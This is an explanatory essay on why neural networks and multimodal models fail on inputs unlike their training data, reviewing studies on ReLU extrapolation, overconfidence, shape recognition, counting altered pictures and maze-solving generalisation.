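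The theorem assumes a network with one layer of ReLU units followed by a linear output layer, trained to minimise squared error. It also assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. No real network meets these conditions, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with various depths, widths and learning rates. Just outside the training range, straight lines fitted these networks' outputs with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

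These networks extrapolated badly on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but well on linear functions when the training data extended in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger if one input had stayed constant during training or some inputs had only been negative. Xu and colleagues connect this to spurious correlations. If every camel in an image collection stands in a desert, the network never sees camels against other backgrounds and may extrapolate incorrectly when it does. Similarly, if every dog in the training data has four legs, the network may extrapolate incorrectly to a dog with a different number.

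ReLU networks can also extrapolate some functions with bends. The absolute value |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so two units can represent it exactly. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero continues |x| beyond it with essentially no error. To extrapolate this well, the network must be able to represent the function, and the training data must include all of its bends. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but if its training data include only three, it has no way to produce the other 47.

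Designers can help by building the non-linear step into the network. The shortest route to a place u on a map obeys the rule

distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u)

If the network already contains the minimum operation, it only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that such networks extrapolated to unfamiliar maps much better than networks that combined neighbours by summing. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) describes another remedy, in which the model starts from a familiar task and moves towards a distant one in small steps. Its error was between a fifth and a half of a standard model's, which grew rapidly in the distant regions. Both remedies require someone to know something about how the new cases relate to the old ones.

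### Why confidence can grow with distance

A classifier has a further step. Its last layer produces a score f_k for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

Far along a straight path, every score is a linear function of distance, so unless the top classes have exactly the same slope, the lead of the highest-scoring class keeps growing. If the score for "cat" leads the score for "dog" by 0.5 for each unit of distance, the probability of "cat" is 62% at distance 1 and 99.3% at distance 10. Hein and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks the probability of the leading class approaches 100% in almost every direction, whatever the input shows.

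They tested this by multiplying the pixel values of random noise by larger and larger factors until a trained network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of these scaled images exceeded the maximum pixel value, and the theorem applies only when inputs can be scaled without limit. But when the researchers brought the values back into the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on over 98% of the images.

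Hein and colleagues also analysed a classifier that avoids this problem. It computes its scores from the distance to each training example, and it gives every class nearly the same probability when an input is far from all of them. Training a ReLU network to be unsure about noise also helped, but on CIFAR-10 it only raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3.

### Drifting back to an average answer

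Other experiments found something close to the opposite. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often approach a constant. The constant is close to the best answer that anyone could give without seeing the input. For training answers y₁ to y_N and a loss L, which measures how bad an answer is, it is

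c* = the c that minimises (1/N) × [L(c, y₁) + … + L(c, y_N)]

For a network trained to estimate people's ages by minimising squared error, c* is the average age in the training data. For a classifier, c* is the frequency of each class, so with ten equally common classes it gives each one a probability of 10%.

Kang and colleagues used eight datasets, three loss functions and several network designs. The shifts included corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, skin images from other countries, and product reviews by new reviewers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The classifier's score ranged from 0.5, if it could not separate the two sets, to 1, if it always could. The network's outputs were generally closer to c* when this score was higher.

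Kang and colleagues also traced the cause. Suppose a layer receives a vector φ from the layer before it and computes Wφ + b. After training, W responds strongly to the few directions in which φ varies across the training examples. An unfamiliar image produces a φ that lies partly outside those directions, so Wφ is smaller. As the signal shrinks further in later layers, the output depends more on the biases b, which are the same for every image. When they calculated what the networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, the result closely matched c*.

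There were exceptions. Handwritten digits altered to mislead a classifier produced larger internal signals than normal digits, and the classifier's outputs moved away from c*. An age-estimating network drifted towards the average age when faces were blurred but gave higher ages when the researchers added grainy noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network treated rough texture as wrinkles.

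These exceptions suggest how a network can become more confident on some unfamiliar inputs and less confident on others. Multiplying pixel values tends to strengthen the signals inside the network, and blurring a picture tends to weaken them, so the kind of change matters as well as its size. Hein and colleagues' measurements fit this. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% confidence on its normal test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers, and 100% on noise that the researchers had adjusted to raise its confidence. Someone who wants a confident wrong answer can therefore look for inputs that strengthen the signals.

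A network's design also matters. Many networks include layer normalisation, which rescales a vector z inside the network:

LN(z) = (z − mean of z) / (standard deviation of z)

Doubling every entry of z doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the result stays the same. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that a single layer norm anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the network's expected output within a fixed limit at any distance from the data. Without one, the output grows without limit for some training sets. In experiments with small networks fitted to a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, the networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it levelled off.

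Levelling off helped on a real problem. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on small proteins and had them predict a structural measurement for larger ones. The networks with layer normalisation reached an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.31 without it, although both scored about 0.6 on proteins of familiar size. But if the true relation is a rising straight line, a network that levels off does worse than one that continues the line. Normalisation also doesn't fully explain the drift towards c*, because Kang and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks without it.

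A language model's fallback answer also depends on the later stages of training, so developers partly choose it, deliberately or not. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model, on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were spread evenly from A to D for questions the model already knew something about, but split evenly between B and C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the model's answers moved towards that B and C split as the questions became less familiar. When the researchers labelled unfamiliar questions from another set "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer instead.

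If a multimodal model gets little usable signal from an image, its best guess is presumably the most common answer to the question. For "How many legs does the dog have?" that is "four". This would be the same answer that models wrongly give for a five-legged dog, but the cause could be different. A clear photograph gives a strong signal for "dog", and that signal may produce the answer "four".

### What it would take to be exactly right

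A straight line and an average answer are both substitutes for the rule that produced the data. Rocha and colleagues argue more generally that a system generalises beyond its training distribution only if it uses a representation "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. This means that the representation's parts and operations correspond to those of the process, so the two agree on every valid input. For x², a program that multiplies x by itself meets this criterion, but a chain of straight pieces does not, however closely it fits between −3 and 3.

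The criterion applies only to what a system uses when it answers. A network can help search for a formula without weakening the result, as long as the formula alone computes the answer. Rocha and colleagues state the general rule that a computed quantity inherits the limits of every fitted component on the path leading to it, but not the limits of components elsewhere.

The difference is largest when a calculation has many steps. If step k adds an error of at most ε_k, and each later step j can magnify an error by a factor of up to L_j, the error after n steps is at most the sum over k of

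ε_k × L_(k+1) × L_(k+2) × … × L_n

If every step adds an error of 0.0001 and can double any earlier error, the error bound after 20 steps is 0.0001 × (2²⁰ − 1), or about 105. Exact steps have ε_k = 0, so no error builds up.

The main experiment uses the function sin(x² + y²), a pattern of circular ripples that get closer together further from the centre. Rocha and colleagues trained on 1,200 points from a quarter of a ring, at distances r between 1 and 2.2, and tested at distances between 2.2 and 4. A program that searched through formulas recovered sin(x² + y²) from the training points. On the distant test points where the answer follows from the sine repeating, its error was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. An ensemble of six neural networks had an error above 4 on the same points, even though the function stays between −1 and 1. The networks disagreed with one another by only about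 a quarter of their error, so their agreement was a poor sign that they were right.

How many of the distant points does repetition settle? Write u for x² + y², which is r². The training points cover u from 1 to 4.84, and the test points cover u from 4.84 to 16. A sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, so a test point has the same answer as any training point whose u is smaller by 2π or 4π. Moving the training range up by 2π covers 7.28 to 11.12, and moving it up by 4π covers 13.57 to 16, where the test range ends. Together these cover

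(3.84 + 2.43) / 11.16 ≈ 56.2%

of the test range. Among the points the researchers actually drew, the share was 56.3%. For those points, the training data already contains the answer for anyone who knows the formula. The formula gives values for the other 43.7% too, but no training point confirms them. The settled points were on average further from the training data than the others (1.16 against 0.82), which is awkward for detectors of unfamiliar inputs that rely on distance.

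The result depends heavily on the building blocks the search was given. The training range covers only 61% of one period, so the data contains no repetition. The repetition comes from the formula, which the search could find because the researchers had included the sine among its building blocks. When they removed it, the search returned a wrong formula, though its much poorer fit to the training data could reveal that it was wrong. When they replaced a neural network's ReLU units with sine units, the network fitted the training data between 6 and 116 times better, but it still did not find the right formula, and its error at new distances fell only from 2.33 to between 1.10 and 1.31.

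Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is neither a theorem nor a claim about accuracy. It is plausible, and comes close to being a definition, if "generalises" means staying exactly right however far an input is from the training data, but it is too strict if the word means giving useful answers on new inputs. A model can recognise a spaniel in a new photograph without reproducing the process that generated such photographs, and CLIP handled many combinations of objects that were missing from its training data.

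Networks can also approximate well on unfamiliar inputs by reusing familiar parts. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) studied networks that restore damaged images. A formula built from small patches of the training images closely predicted the networks' outputs, even for images unlike the training set. The match was especially close when the noise was strong. A new image may differ greatly from every training image as a whole and still consist of patches that closely resemble patches in the training set.

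### From small networks to large models

Several of these results don't carry over directly to large multimodal models. Nearly all such models are transformers, whose layers use attention to combine information from different positions in the input. Attention multiplies together quantities that each depend on the input, so a transformer does not apply one linear map per region, even if some of its components do. Normalisation inside the model limits how large the signals can grow. Pixel values have a maximum and text tokens come from a fixed list, so nobody can move an input arbitrarily far from the training data. The infinitely wide networks in the theorems are also a poor description of how large models learn their internal features.

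But transformers fail far from the data in their own ways. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses transformers that predict missing values in tables by comparing a new row with example rows. Attention normally gives more weight to the relevant examples. The paper proves that if a new row is so unfamiliar that attention weights all the examples about equally, the model gives the same prediction for every such row. This is another return to a constant, although the proof assumes the equal weighting.

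It is also hard to tell whether a transformer has learned a rule or only a close approximation of one. When a prompt contains pairs of numbers related by a line, transformers trained for the task can predict the next value, and some theorists concluded that they carry out least squares, the standard method for fitting a line. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which such transformers failed once the distribution of prompts changed, although least squares would have kept working. The review also calls the theory unsettled. The experiments used models trained for this one task, so they provide little evidence of what a leading model of late 2026 can do.

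The strongest reason not to apply the x² example to current models is that a language model can write a program and have a computer run it. Asked for the square of 200, it can write code that returns exactly 40,000, whatever its own layers would compute. Under Rocha and colleagues' path rule, the fitted network produced the program but does not do the multiplication. If a system finds a program and then runs it, they count that program as an exact rule in this sense. They also cite a comparison on ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, in which models that wrote programs did better at precise calculation and at combining several ideas, while models that predicted the answer directly did better on puzzles that depended on vaguer visual impressions.

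A model can still choose the wrong program or misread the picture. The invented rule about a row of six dogs starts from one, doubles the total for each dog facing left and subtracts one for each dog facing right. For the sequence left, left, right, left, right, right, the totals are 2, 4, 3, 6, 5 and 4. A model could write a flawless program for this rule but misread only the first dog as facing right, which would make the totals 0, 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4. The program would execute the rule exactly and still return −4 instead of 4, because the directions came from the fitted parts of the model that process the image.

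## Where in the model an unfamiliar image goes wrong

When a model misreports which way one dog in a row of six is facing, the mistake could have arisen in any of the model's three parts. The encoder may have produced vectors that don't record the dog's direction. The connector may have lost that information on the way to the language model, or the language model may have received it and given it too little weight. Information lost in one part is unavailable to the later ones, so researchers can check each part's output for it. If the connector's output still contains it, the fault must be in the language model.

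The evidence on each part comes from different experiments with different models, so it doesn't trace any single error from start to finish. Encoders are weak at recognising shapes. But on several kinds of unfamiliar image, they capture more than the model's answers reflect, which means much of the failure happens in the later parts.

### Recognising objects by their outlines

Image-recognition networks are worse than people at recognising a cat from its shadow, according to a study that Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026) reports that the researchers took 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and removed different kinds of information from them. Some pictures became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur,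 with no recognisable outline. In others, rows of small objects filled the frame, which kept the details but destroyed the usual outline. The researchers then compared people's answers with those of more than 200 networks of widely varying design and training.

People did better than the networks when only the silhouette remained, and no network fully reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. *Mensch besser als KI* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) mentions cats that the networks misclassified as "crossword puzzle", one of ImageNet's categories.

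*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* compared people and neural networks on pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. People told to go by shape named the right object in 87% of trials. Five of the best networks named the object that matched the outline in 35% of trials and the one that matched the texture in 27%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the networks weren't given the same instruction, but even if both answers count as correct, their total is only 62%. In the other 38% of trials they named neither object, so a preference for texture can explain only part of their difficulty.

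*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses a different method to make shape the only useful information. The test uses pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square patches in different arrangements. In one pair, the patches form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other, so a network can't tell the two apart by checking which patches are present. As the title indicates, vision models differ in how well they process overall shape.

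Researchers disagree about whether networks rely mainly on texture. Much of the evidence comes from testing whether outline or texture determines a network's answer in hybrid pictures where the two conflict. Tom Burgert, Oliver Stoll and colleagues instead suppressed features in a controlled way, and concluded that convolutional networks, which build their description of a picture from small neighbourhoods of pixels, are not biased towards texture when trained on ImageNet (BIFOLD, *Rethinking how models "see"*). Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, calls the literature "split and unresolved", but argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks will stay biased towards texture however much data they are trained on, because the bias comes from their design.

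Kato and colleagues' silhouettes avoid part of this dispute, because a black silhouette has no competing texture, but they don't settle why the networks fail. Voss (2026) reports in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* that the study's leading explanation is training: textures and labels go together so reliably in millions of photographs that a network learns texture first. Black silhouettes are also rare among photographs, so part of the gap may come from the unfamiliar style. Similarly, CLIP did much worse on drawings and paintings when its training data contained only natural photographs.

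Multimodal models have a similar weakness. *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (University of Auckland, 2026) describes research that gave such models neuropsychological tests of the kind clinicians use to find visual problems after brain damage. The models could name real objects but struggled with seemingly simpler tasks, such as identifying geometric shapes. This combination is extremely rare in people. One explanation is that training data contains plenty of named objects but few captions that give the exact size, shape and position of lines.

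None of these tests shows by itself that the encoder lost the shape. To name a silhouette, a network has to produce different vectors for cats and cars, then link those vectors to the right names. It can fail at the second step even when the first succeeds.

### When the model lacks the link from image to word

Zhang, Li and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (2025). They tested 15 models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3, on 20 collections of images. On 11 collections of mostly everyday subjects, in photographs, drawings and other styles, Gemini averaged 81.6%, while the best earlier specialised methods averaged 75.7%. On the other nine collections, which were medical and molecular, the specialised methods averaged 79.9%, Gemini 45.6% and GPT-4 42.6%. Random guessing would have averaged 38.3%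 on these nine.

Zhang and colleagues considered three explanations for why models fail on unfamiliar images. The models might misunderstand the scientific terms in the question, their encoders might fail to extract the relevant features, or the models might lack the link between the features and the terms. The researchers call the last a mapping deficiency.

One test of the first explanation added background to the questions, including the field of study, the expertise required and a description of each category. Gemini's average rose by only 1.4 points, while GPT-4's fell by 22.8. On three of the four molecular collections, GPT-4 scored between 2% and 6%, although each question had only two possible answers and random guessing would get about 50%. Scores that low suggest that GPT-4 often gave no usable answer, so its results are weak evidence of whether the extra background helped.

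A separate test of whether the models understood the instructions was more informative. GPT-4o wrote questions about the instructions, Gemini and a Qwen model answered them, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 10. Both models scored at least 9, while randomly shuffled answers scored 3 or less. The grading seems lenient, because GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, scored as high as 6.7. Still, misunderstanding the task probably didn't cause the failures.

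For the second explanation, Zhang and colleagues used a method called linear probing. They took the vector v that CLIP's encoder produces for each image and trained a simple classifier on it, which computes a score for each category k:

score_k = w_k · v + b_k

The classifier picks the category with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights w_k and constants b_k, not the encoder. Because the classifier can only weight the numbers in v and add them up, it does well on new images only if the encoder's vectors already separate the categories fairly cleanly.

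The image encoders had captured features that distinguish categories of skin lesions and lung CT scans, although nobody had trained them for the purpose. A probe on CLIP's encoder classified 84% of the skin lesions correctly, compared with 21.9% when CLIP matched the same images to category names. On the CT scans, the probe got 83%, compared with 50% for matching. The encoders of open multimodal models did about as well as CLIP's.

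This is good evidence against a blind encoder, but a probe learns from labelled examples and will use any difference that predicts the label. If the scans of sick patients came from a different hospital, for example, the probe could succeed by detecting that hospital's scanner. High accuracy therefore shows that the vectors contain something correlated with the right answer, which may not be the sign of disease a doctor would use.

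The first two explanations now looked weaker, so the researchers attributed the errors to the mapping. They supported this by placing labelled examples in the prompt, known as in-context examples. These show the model which kind of image goes with which label without changing its parameters. The table gives the accuracies Zhang and colleagues measured, in per cent. They used a simplified test with equal numbers of images per category, so the starting scores differ from those in the main experiment.

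| Images | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, eight examples | Gemini 1.5, no examples | Gemini 1.5, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (XCOVFour) | 45.3 | 84.3 | 74.2 | 79.8 |
| Chest X-rays (NIH-Chest) | 63.4 | 73.6 | 58.5 | 69.3 |
| CT scans of lungs | 50.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 81.3 |
| Skin lesions | 54.4 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 75.6 |
| Wild animals | 64.2 | 92.7 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Tissue slides | 50.0 | 45.2 | 53.2 | 50.4 |
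| Molecules (average of three sets) | 40.4 | 40.8 | 47.3 | 50.4 |

Eight examples can't teach a model much about lungs, so a jump from 45% to 84% suggests that it already had most of what it needed. In-context examples don't change the encoder or the connector. If GPT-4 and Gemini have the usual three parts, the connector must already have been passing on enough information to tell many of these images apart, and the missing mapping was in the language model. This experiment is the best evidence for a "mapping deficiency", and it suggests that the deficiency isn't in the connector, even though the term can give that impression.

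The examples did little or nothing for tissue slides and molecules. Zhang and colleagues suggest that predicting how a molecule behaves takes specialised knowledge that a few examples can't supply. That is plausible, but with these images the test can't distinguish a missing link from missing features. A linear probe got 76% or 77% on two of the molecular collections, so some useful features reach the encoder's output, and eight examples may be too few for the language model to find them.

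The choice of examples also affects the result. Examples from a related domain, such as a different group of skin images, helped nearly as much as examples from the domain being tested. But when the examples contained more of one category than another, the mix of categories in the models' answers changed. Gemini's accuracy on the XCOVFour X-rays was 82.8% with four examples of each category and 73.2% with one of one category and seven of the other. Models can also learn wrong links from misleading examples, which did more damage. On a test with coloured digits, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 89.6% with no examples to 49% with two that paired the categories with the wrong domains, although it recovered to 80.3% with eight.

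All the models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones have probably learned from many more medical images. The distinction between missing features and a missing link still holds, though. If the features are missing, the encoder needs retraining, but if only the link is missing, a few good examples may be enough.

### When the model knows too much

In the medical tests, the models had too little knowledge about the images. When a model is shown a five-legged dog, its strong link from "dog" to "four legs" produces the wrong answer.

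*Vision Language Models are Biased*, by An Vo, Khai-Nguyen Nguyen and colleagues, gave an early measurement of this in 2025. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, named the subject and counted its parts with 100% accuracy on 66 unaltered pictures of animals, logos, flags, chess pieces and game boards. The researchers then altered such pictures by adding a leg to a dog, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard. They also tested optical illusions and patterned grids. Average counting accuracy across the seven kinds of picture was 17.05%, with 2.5% for mammals with an extra leg and 0.44% for car logos. Overall, 75.7% of the answers matched what the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern.

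Two further experiments suggest that the background and the subject's name both lead the models to wrong answers by strengthening their expectation of the usual count. Removing the background from the altered pictures raised accuracy by 21 points. Writing the subject's name on the altered pictures, such as "Adidas" on a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by two to six points.

An expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids of dice or tally marks that followed a regular pattern, then altered one cell. The models couldn't have memorised these grids, which had never been on the internet, but they still tended to give the number that the neighbouring cells implied.

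A simpler explanation, that the resolution was too low, seems unlikely. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers presented each picture at three sizes, from 384 to 1,152 pixels along the longer side. A thin leg may occupy less than one position in the encoder's output. Enlarging the picture adds no detail, but it spreads the leg over more positions, which should have raised accuracy if the encoder had been losing the leg.

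The average of 17.05% overstates how much the models depended on expectation, because some of the tasks are hard for other reasons. A chessboard can hold 32 pieces, and models often miscount large numbers of objects even when they have no reason to expect a particular total. Showing that expectation causes the errors requires pictures in which the objects are easy to count.

### Counting ears, wheels and tails

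Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues designed CounterCount for this purpose. It has 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects and 228 kinds of part. For each pair, an image generator made a realistic picture of a familiar subject, such as a rabbit with two ears, then changed the number of one part, giving the rabbit four ears but keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. People checked every pair and had the generator redo those that failed. Most of the counts are small.

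The models chose the count from four options because multimodal models tend to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions. The researchers tested 14 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families and two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off unless otherwise stated.

The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but those figures are majority votes among 25 people who each had a few seconds per picture, and voting hides individual mistakes. If each person were right only 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. So one person answering alone might do worse than 97.5%. But the vote does show that the altered parts were clearly visible and that people agreed on the count.

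Every model did worse on the altered pictures, and a high score on the normal ones did not guarantee a high score on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scored 64.6% on the altered pictures. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same family, except in the Gemma-3 family.

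The wrong answers are the main evidence that expectation caused the drop. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong count for 11.4%, so the usual count made up

39.1 / (39.1 + 11.4) ≈ 77%

of the errors. A model that picked at random among the three wrong options would choose any one of them a third of the time. The multiple-choice format didn't produce the effect either. When the models had to supply the number themselves, they averaged 46.8% on the altered pictures, and about 74% of their errors were the usual count.

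Missing parts misled the models more often than extra ones. The models gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time when the edit had removed something, such as one of a dog's four legs, compared with 22% to 36% when it had added something. Accuracy on altered pictures also varied by subject. It was 82% for housing but only 20% for bugs, for which the models gave the usual count 73% of the time.

Weak counting is also part of the problem. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. On normal pictures, it did not fall as the numbers grew, presumably because a model that has learned that spiders have eight legs doesn't need to count them. Poor counting and strong expectations can reinforce each other, because the usual number is a sensible guess when a model's count is unreliable, and in ordinary photographs that guess is nearly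 always right.

### Four attempts to shift the answer

Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, asking about an "animal" instead of a "parrot". This should help if a model gives the usual count because it has recognised the subject. Accuracy and bias stayed almost the same, so the image alone is enough to trigger the expectation of the usual count.

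They then blurred the picture, leaving only the parts to be counted sharp. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, and the share of answers with the usual count fell by 4.8. This fall suggests that the usual count came from a strong signal for the subject. Networks can also drift towards the most common answer when they receive a weak signal, but in that case blurring should have raised the share. The gain in accuracy is much smaller than the 21 points that Vo and colleagues gained by removing backgrounds, but the models and pictures differ, and the animal can still be identified from a sharp leg or feather in a blurred picture.

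Next, the researchers warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to "count only what you actually see". This also raised accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The same warning raised people's accuracy from 97.5% to 97.8%, but they had almost no room to improve. The models had far more room, so if they could count the parts reliably but didn't rely on the result, a direct instruction should have helped them much more.

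Switching on reasoning had a similar effect. Four models, a small and a large one from each of two families, could generate up to 16,384 tokens before answering. Their accuracy rose by an average of 3.8 points in the multiple-choice version and 4.6 when they supplied the number. Vo and colleagues had found earlier that accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then declined. Longer reasoning may not have caused the decline, since models may reason longer about harder pictures. But longer reasoning doesn't improve the image vectors the model already has. Vo and colleagues also observed that models with access to tools used them too little on these pictures.

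For the last experiment, Alzahrani and colleagues intervened inside the models, in the attention that combines information from different positions. Attention runs in parallel in many units called heads. At the position that produces the answer, a head computes a score z_j for every position j in the sequence, including the image positions, and converts the scores into weights with softmax:

a_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n))

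The head then adds up information from all positions in proportion to these weights. A position with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing, even if it encodes the fifth leg perfectly.

The researchers had marked the altered parts of each picture, so they could measure how much attention went to those positions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they received 35.2% more attention when the model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma-3-4B the difference was 19.6%. This is only a correlation. A large, conspicuous extra ear might attract more attention and also be easier to count, without the extra attention causing the correct count.

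To test for a cause, they changed the scores directly. Let T be the image positions that cover the counted parts and B the other image positions. In selected heads, each score z becomes

z + log(α) for positions in T
z + log(β) for positions in B

with α at least 1 and β between 0 and 1. Because the weights depend on e^z, and e^(z + log α) = α × e^z, adding log(α) multiplies a position's share by α before the weights are scaled to add up to one again. Suppose the legs of a dog receive 2% of a head's attention, the rest of the image 48% and the text 50%. With α = 3 and β = 1, the share of the legs becomes

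(3 × 0.02) / (3 × 0.02 + 0.48 + 0.50) ≈ 5.8%

Setting β to zero removes the rest of the image from that head's calculation, and the share rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.50), or about 10.7%.

The 12 settings tested on each model combined one of the two versions, an α of 2 or 3, and the 5%, 7% or 10% of heads that already focused most on the marked regions. Counting only each model's best setting, accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points across the 14 open models, and the share of answers with the usual count fell by 4.0 points.

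### How much a gain of 3.3 points can show

Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models have the visual evidence but underuse it. They argue that changing attention weights adds nothing to the image vectors, so if a model answers wrongly before the change and correctly after it, those vectors must already have contained the information behind the correct answer. For the pictures where this happened, the reasoning is sound as long as the improvement wasn't luck.

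Some of the gain may be due to chance, because the researchers picked the best of 12 settings for each model. Suppose a setting had no real effect but changed whether 5% of the answers were correct, as often for the better as for the worse. With 554 pictures, chance would typically move a model's accuracy by about one percentage point in either direction, and the best of 12 independent settings would show an average gain of about 1.5 points. The real settings overlap, so the inflation is probably smaller if the 5% figure is about right. The researchers present the result as an upper bound on what this method can do.

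The intervention also gives the model help it wouldn't normally have. A person who knew what had changed marked the region, and the software directed the model to it. This adds no detail to the image vectors, but the model no longer has to find the relevant ones by itself, which may be much of the difficulty.

More importantly, redirecting attention closed only about 8% of the 42.1-point gap between normal and altered pictures. Even if the gains from blurring, warning, reasoning and redirecting attention did not overlap at all, they would total 15.7 points, little more than a third of the gap. I would expect much larger gains if the evidence were fully available and attention were the only obstacle.

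The rest could have at least two explanations. The image vectors may often lack a clear record of the number of parts, in which case no amount of attention could recover it. Or the record may be there, but reweighting a few heads may be too crude to extract it. For instance, earlier layers may already have combined the leg's information with everything else about the dog, so boosting the original positions comes too late. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It supports the researchers' more careful wording, that the evidence is "partially available", but it doesn't show that underuse explains most of the errors.

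A linear probe like the one Zhang and colleagues used would test this more directly. Researchers could train a simple classifier to read the number of legs from the image vectors of some altered pictures, then test it on others. If the probe scored 90% where the full model scored 50%, the language model would clearly be failing to use information in the vectors. If the probe also scored 50%, the encoder and connector would be the more likely source of the error, though the vectors might still encode the count in a form too complicated for a linear classifier to read.

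CounterCount has other limits. All its pictures come from an image generator, since it is hard to find two real photographs that differ only in the number of a rabbit's ears. This alone can't explain the drop, because the models did well on the normal versions, which are also generated. But editing may leave subtle traces, so photographs of real three-legged dogs would be a useful check. The main results also come from models with reasoning switched off, and CounterCount tested reasoning on only four models, none of them closed.

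The experiment also did not include the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 were recent at the time, but neither was its developer's best. The figure of 49.5% therefore describes small and medium-sized models that answer immediately. It may be much too low for the leading models of late 2026, the best of which got at least 96% on Humanity's First Exam, a set of questions that people find easy.

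## How experiments separate a learned rule from a memorised pattern

A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs may have no counting procedure, or it may have one and not use it. Because the leading models' training data is secret, researchers study this question in smaller models, using training data they create themselves. They either train a model from scratch or fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a small set of new examples.

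The usual experiment uses a task with a rule that covers every possible input, such as addition or finding a path through a maze. Researchers leave a whole region of inputs out of training, such as all mazes above a certain size, and then test the model on that region. A model that learned the rule should still succeed there, while one that memorised patterns should fail. An ordinary test is weaker evidence because its items, although new, come from the same distribution as the training examples.

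### Finding a path on larger maps

In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, researchers used FrozenLake, a game on a square grid. The player has to reach a treasure by moving up, down, left or right without falling into a lake. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small multimodal model, on 1,000 maps: 100 of 3×3 squares, 200 of 4×4, 300 of 5×5 and 400 of 6×6. They measured how far the player starts from the treasure as

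distance = the larger of (rows apart, columns apart)

which cannot exceed 5 on a 6×6 map. The held-out maps ranged from 7×7 to 10×10. On many of these, the player happens to start close to the treasure, so the path would fit on a training map. The researchers therefore made a second held-out set with distances of at least 6.

All versions of the model learned from the same 1,000 maps, but some received each map as a picture and others as text, such as a list of coordinates for the player, the treasure and the lakes. The written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, also varied. In the "description" format, the model explains each move in words. In the "coordinates" format, it restates where everything is after each move. A third format follows A*, a standard search algorithm, and lists the squares still to explore, the squares already explored and how the search reached each one. The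 table gives average accuracies in per cent.

| Map given as | Written reasoning | Training sizes | Larger maps, any distance | Larger maps, distance 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | None | 74 | 31 | 1 |
| Picture | Description | 80 | 29 | 3 |
| Coordinates | None | 87 | 60 | 7 |
| Coordinates | Description | 91 | 59 | 9 |
| Coordinates | Coordinates | 93 | 88 | 75 |
| Coordinates | Coordinates and description | 95 | 92 | 83 |
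| Coordinates | A* search | 98 | 89 | 74 |

Models that wrote no reasoning, or only descriptions, did about as badly at long distances as you would expect from pure pattern prediction, while those that restated the coordinates kept most of their accuracy. The researchers suspect that restating the map helps the model keep track of its progress. It also lets each decision depend on the latest map alone, so a long path becomes a series of short problems like those in training. When the researchers added every shortest solution for the same 1,000 maps, accuracy at long distances rose from 83% to 91%.

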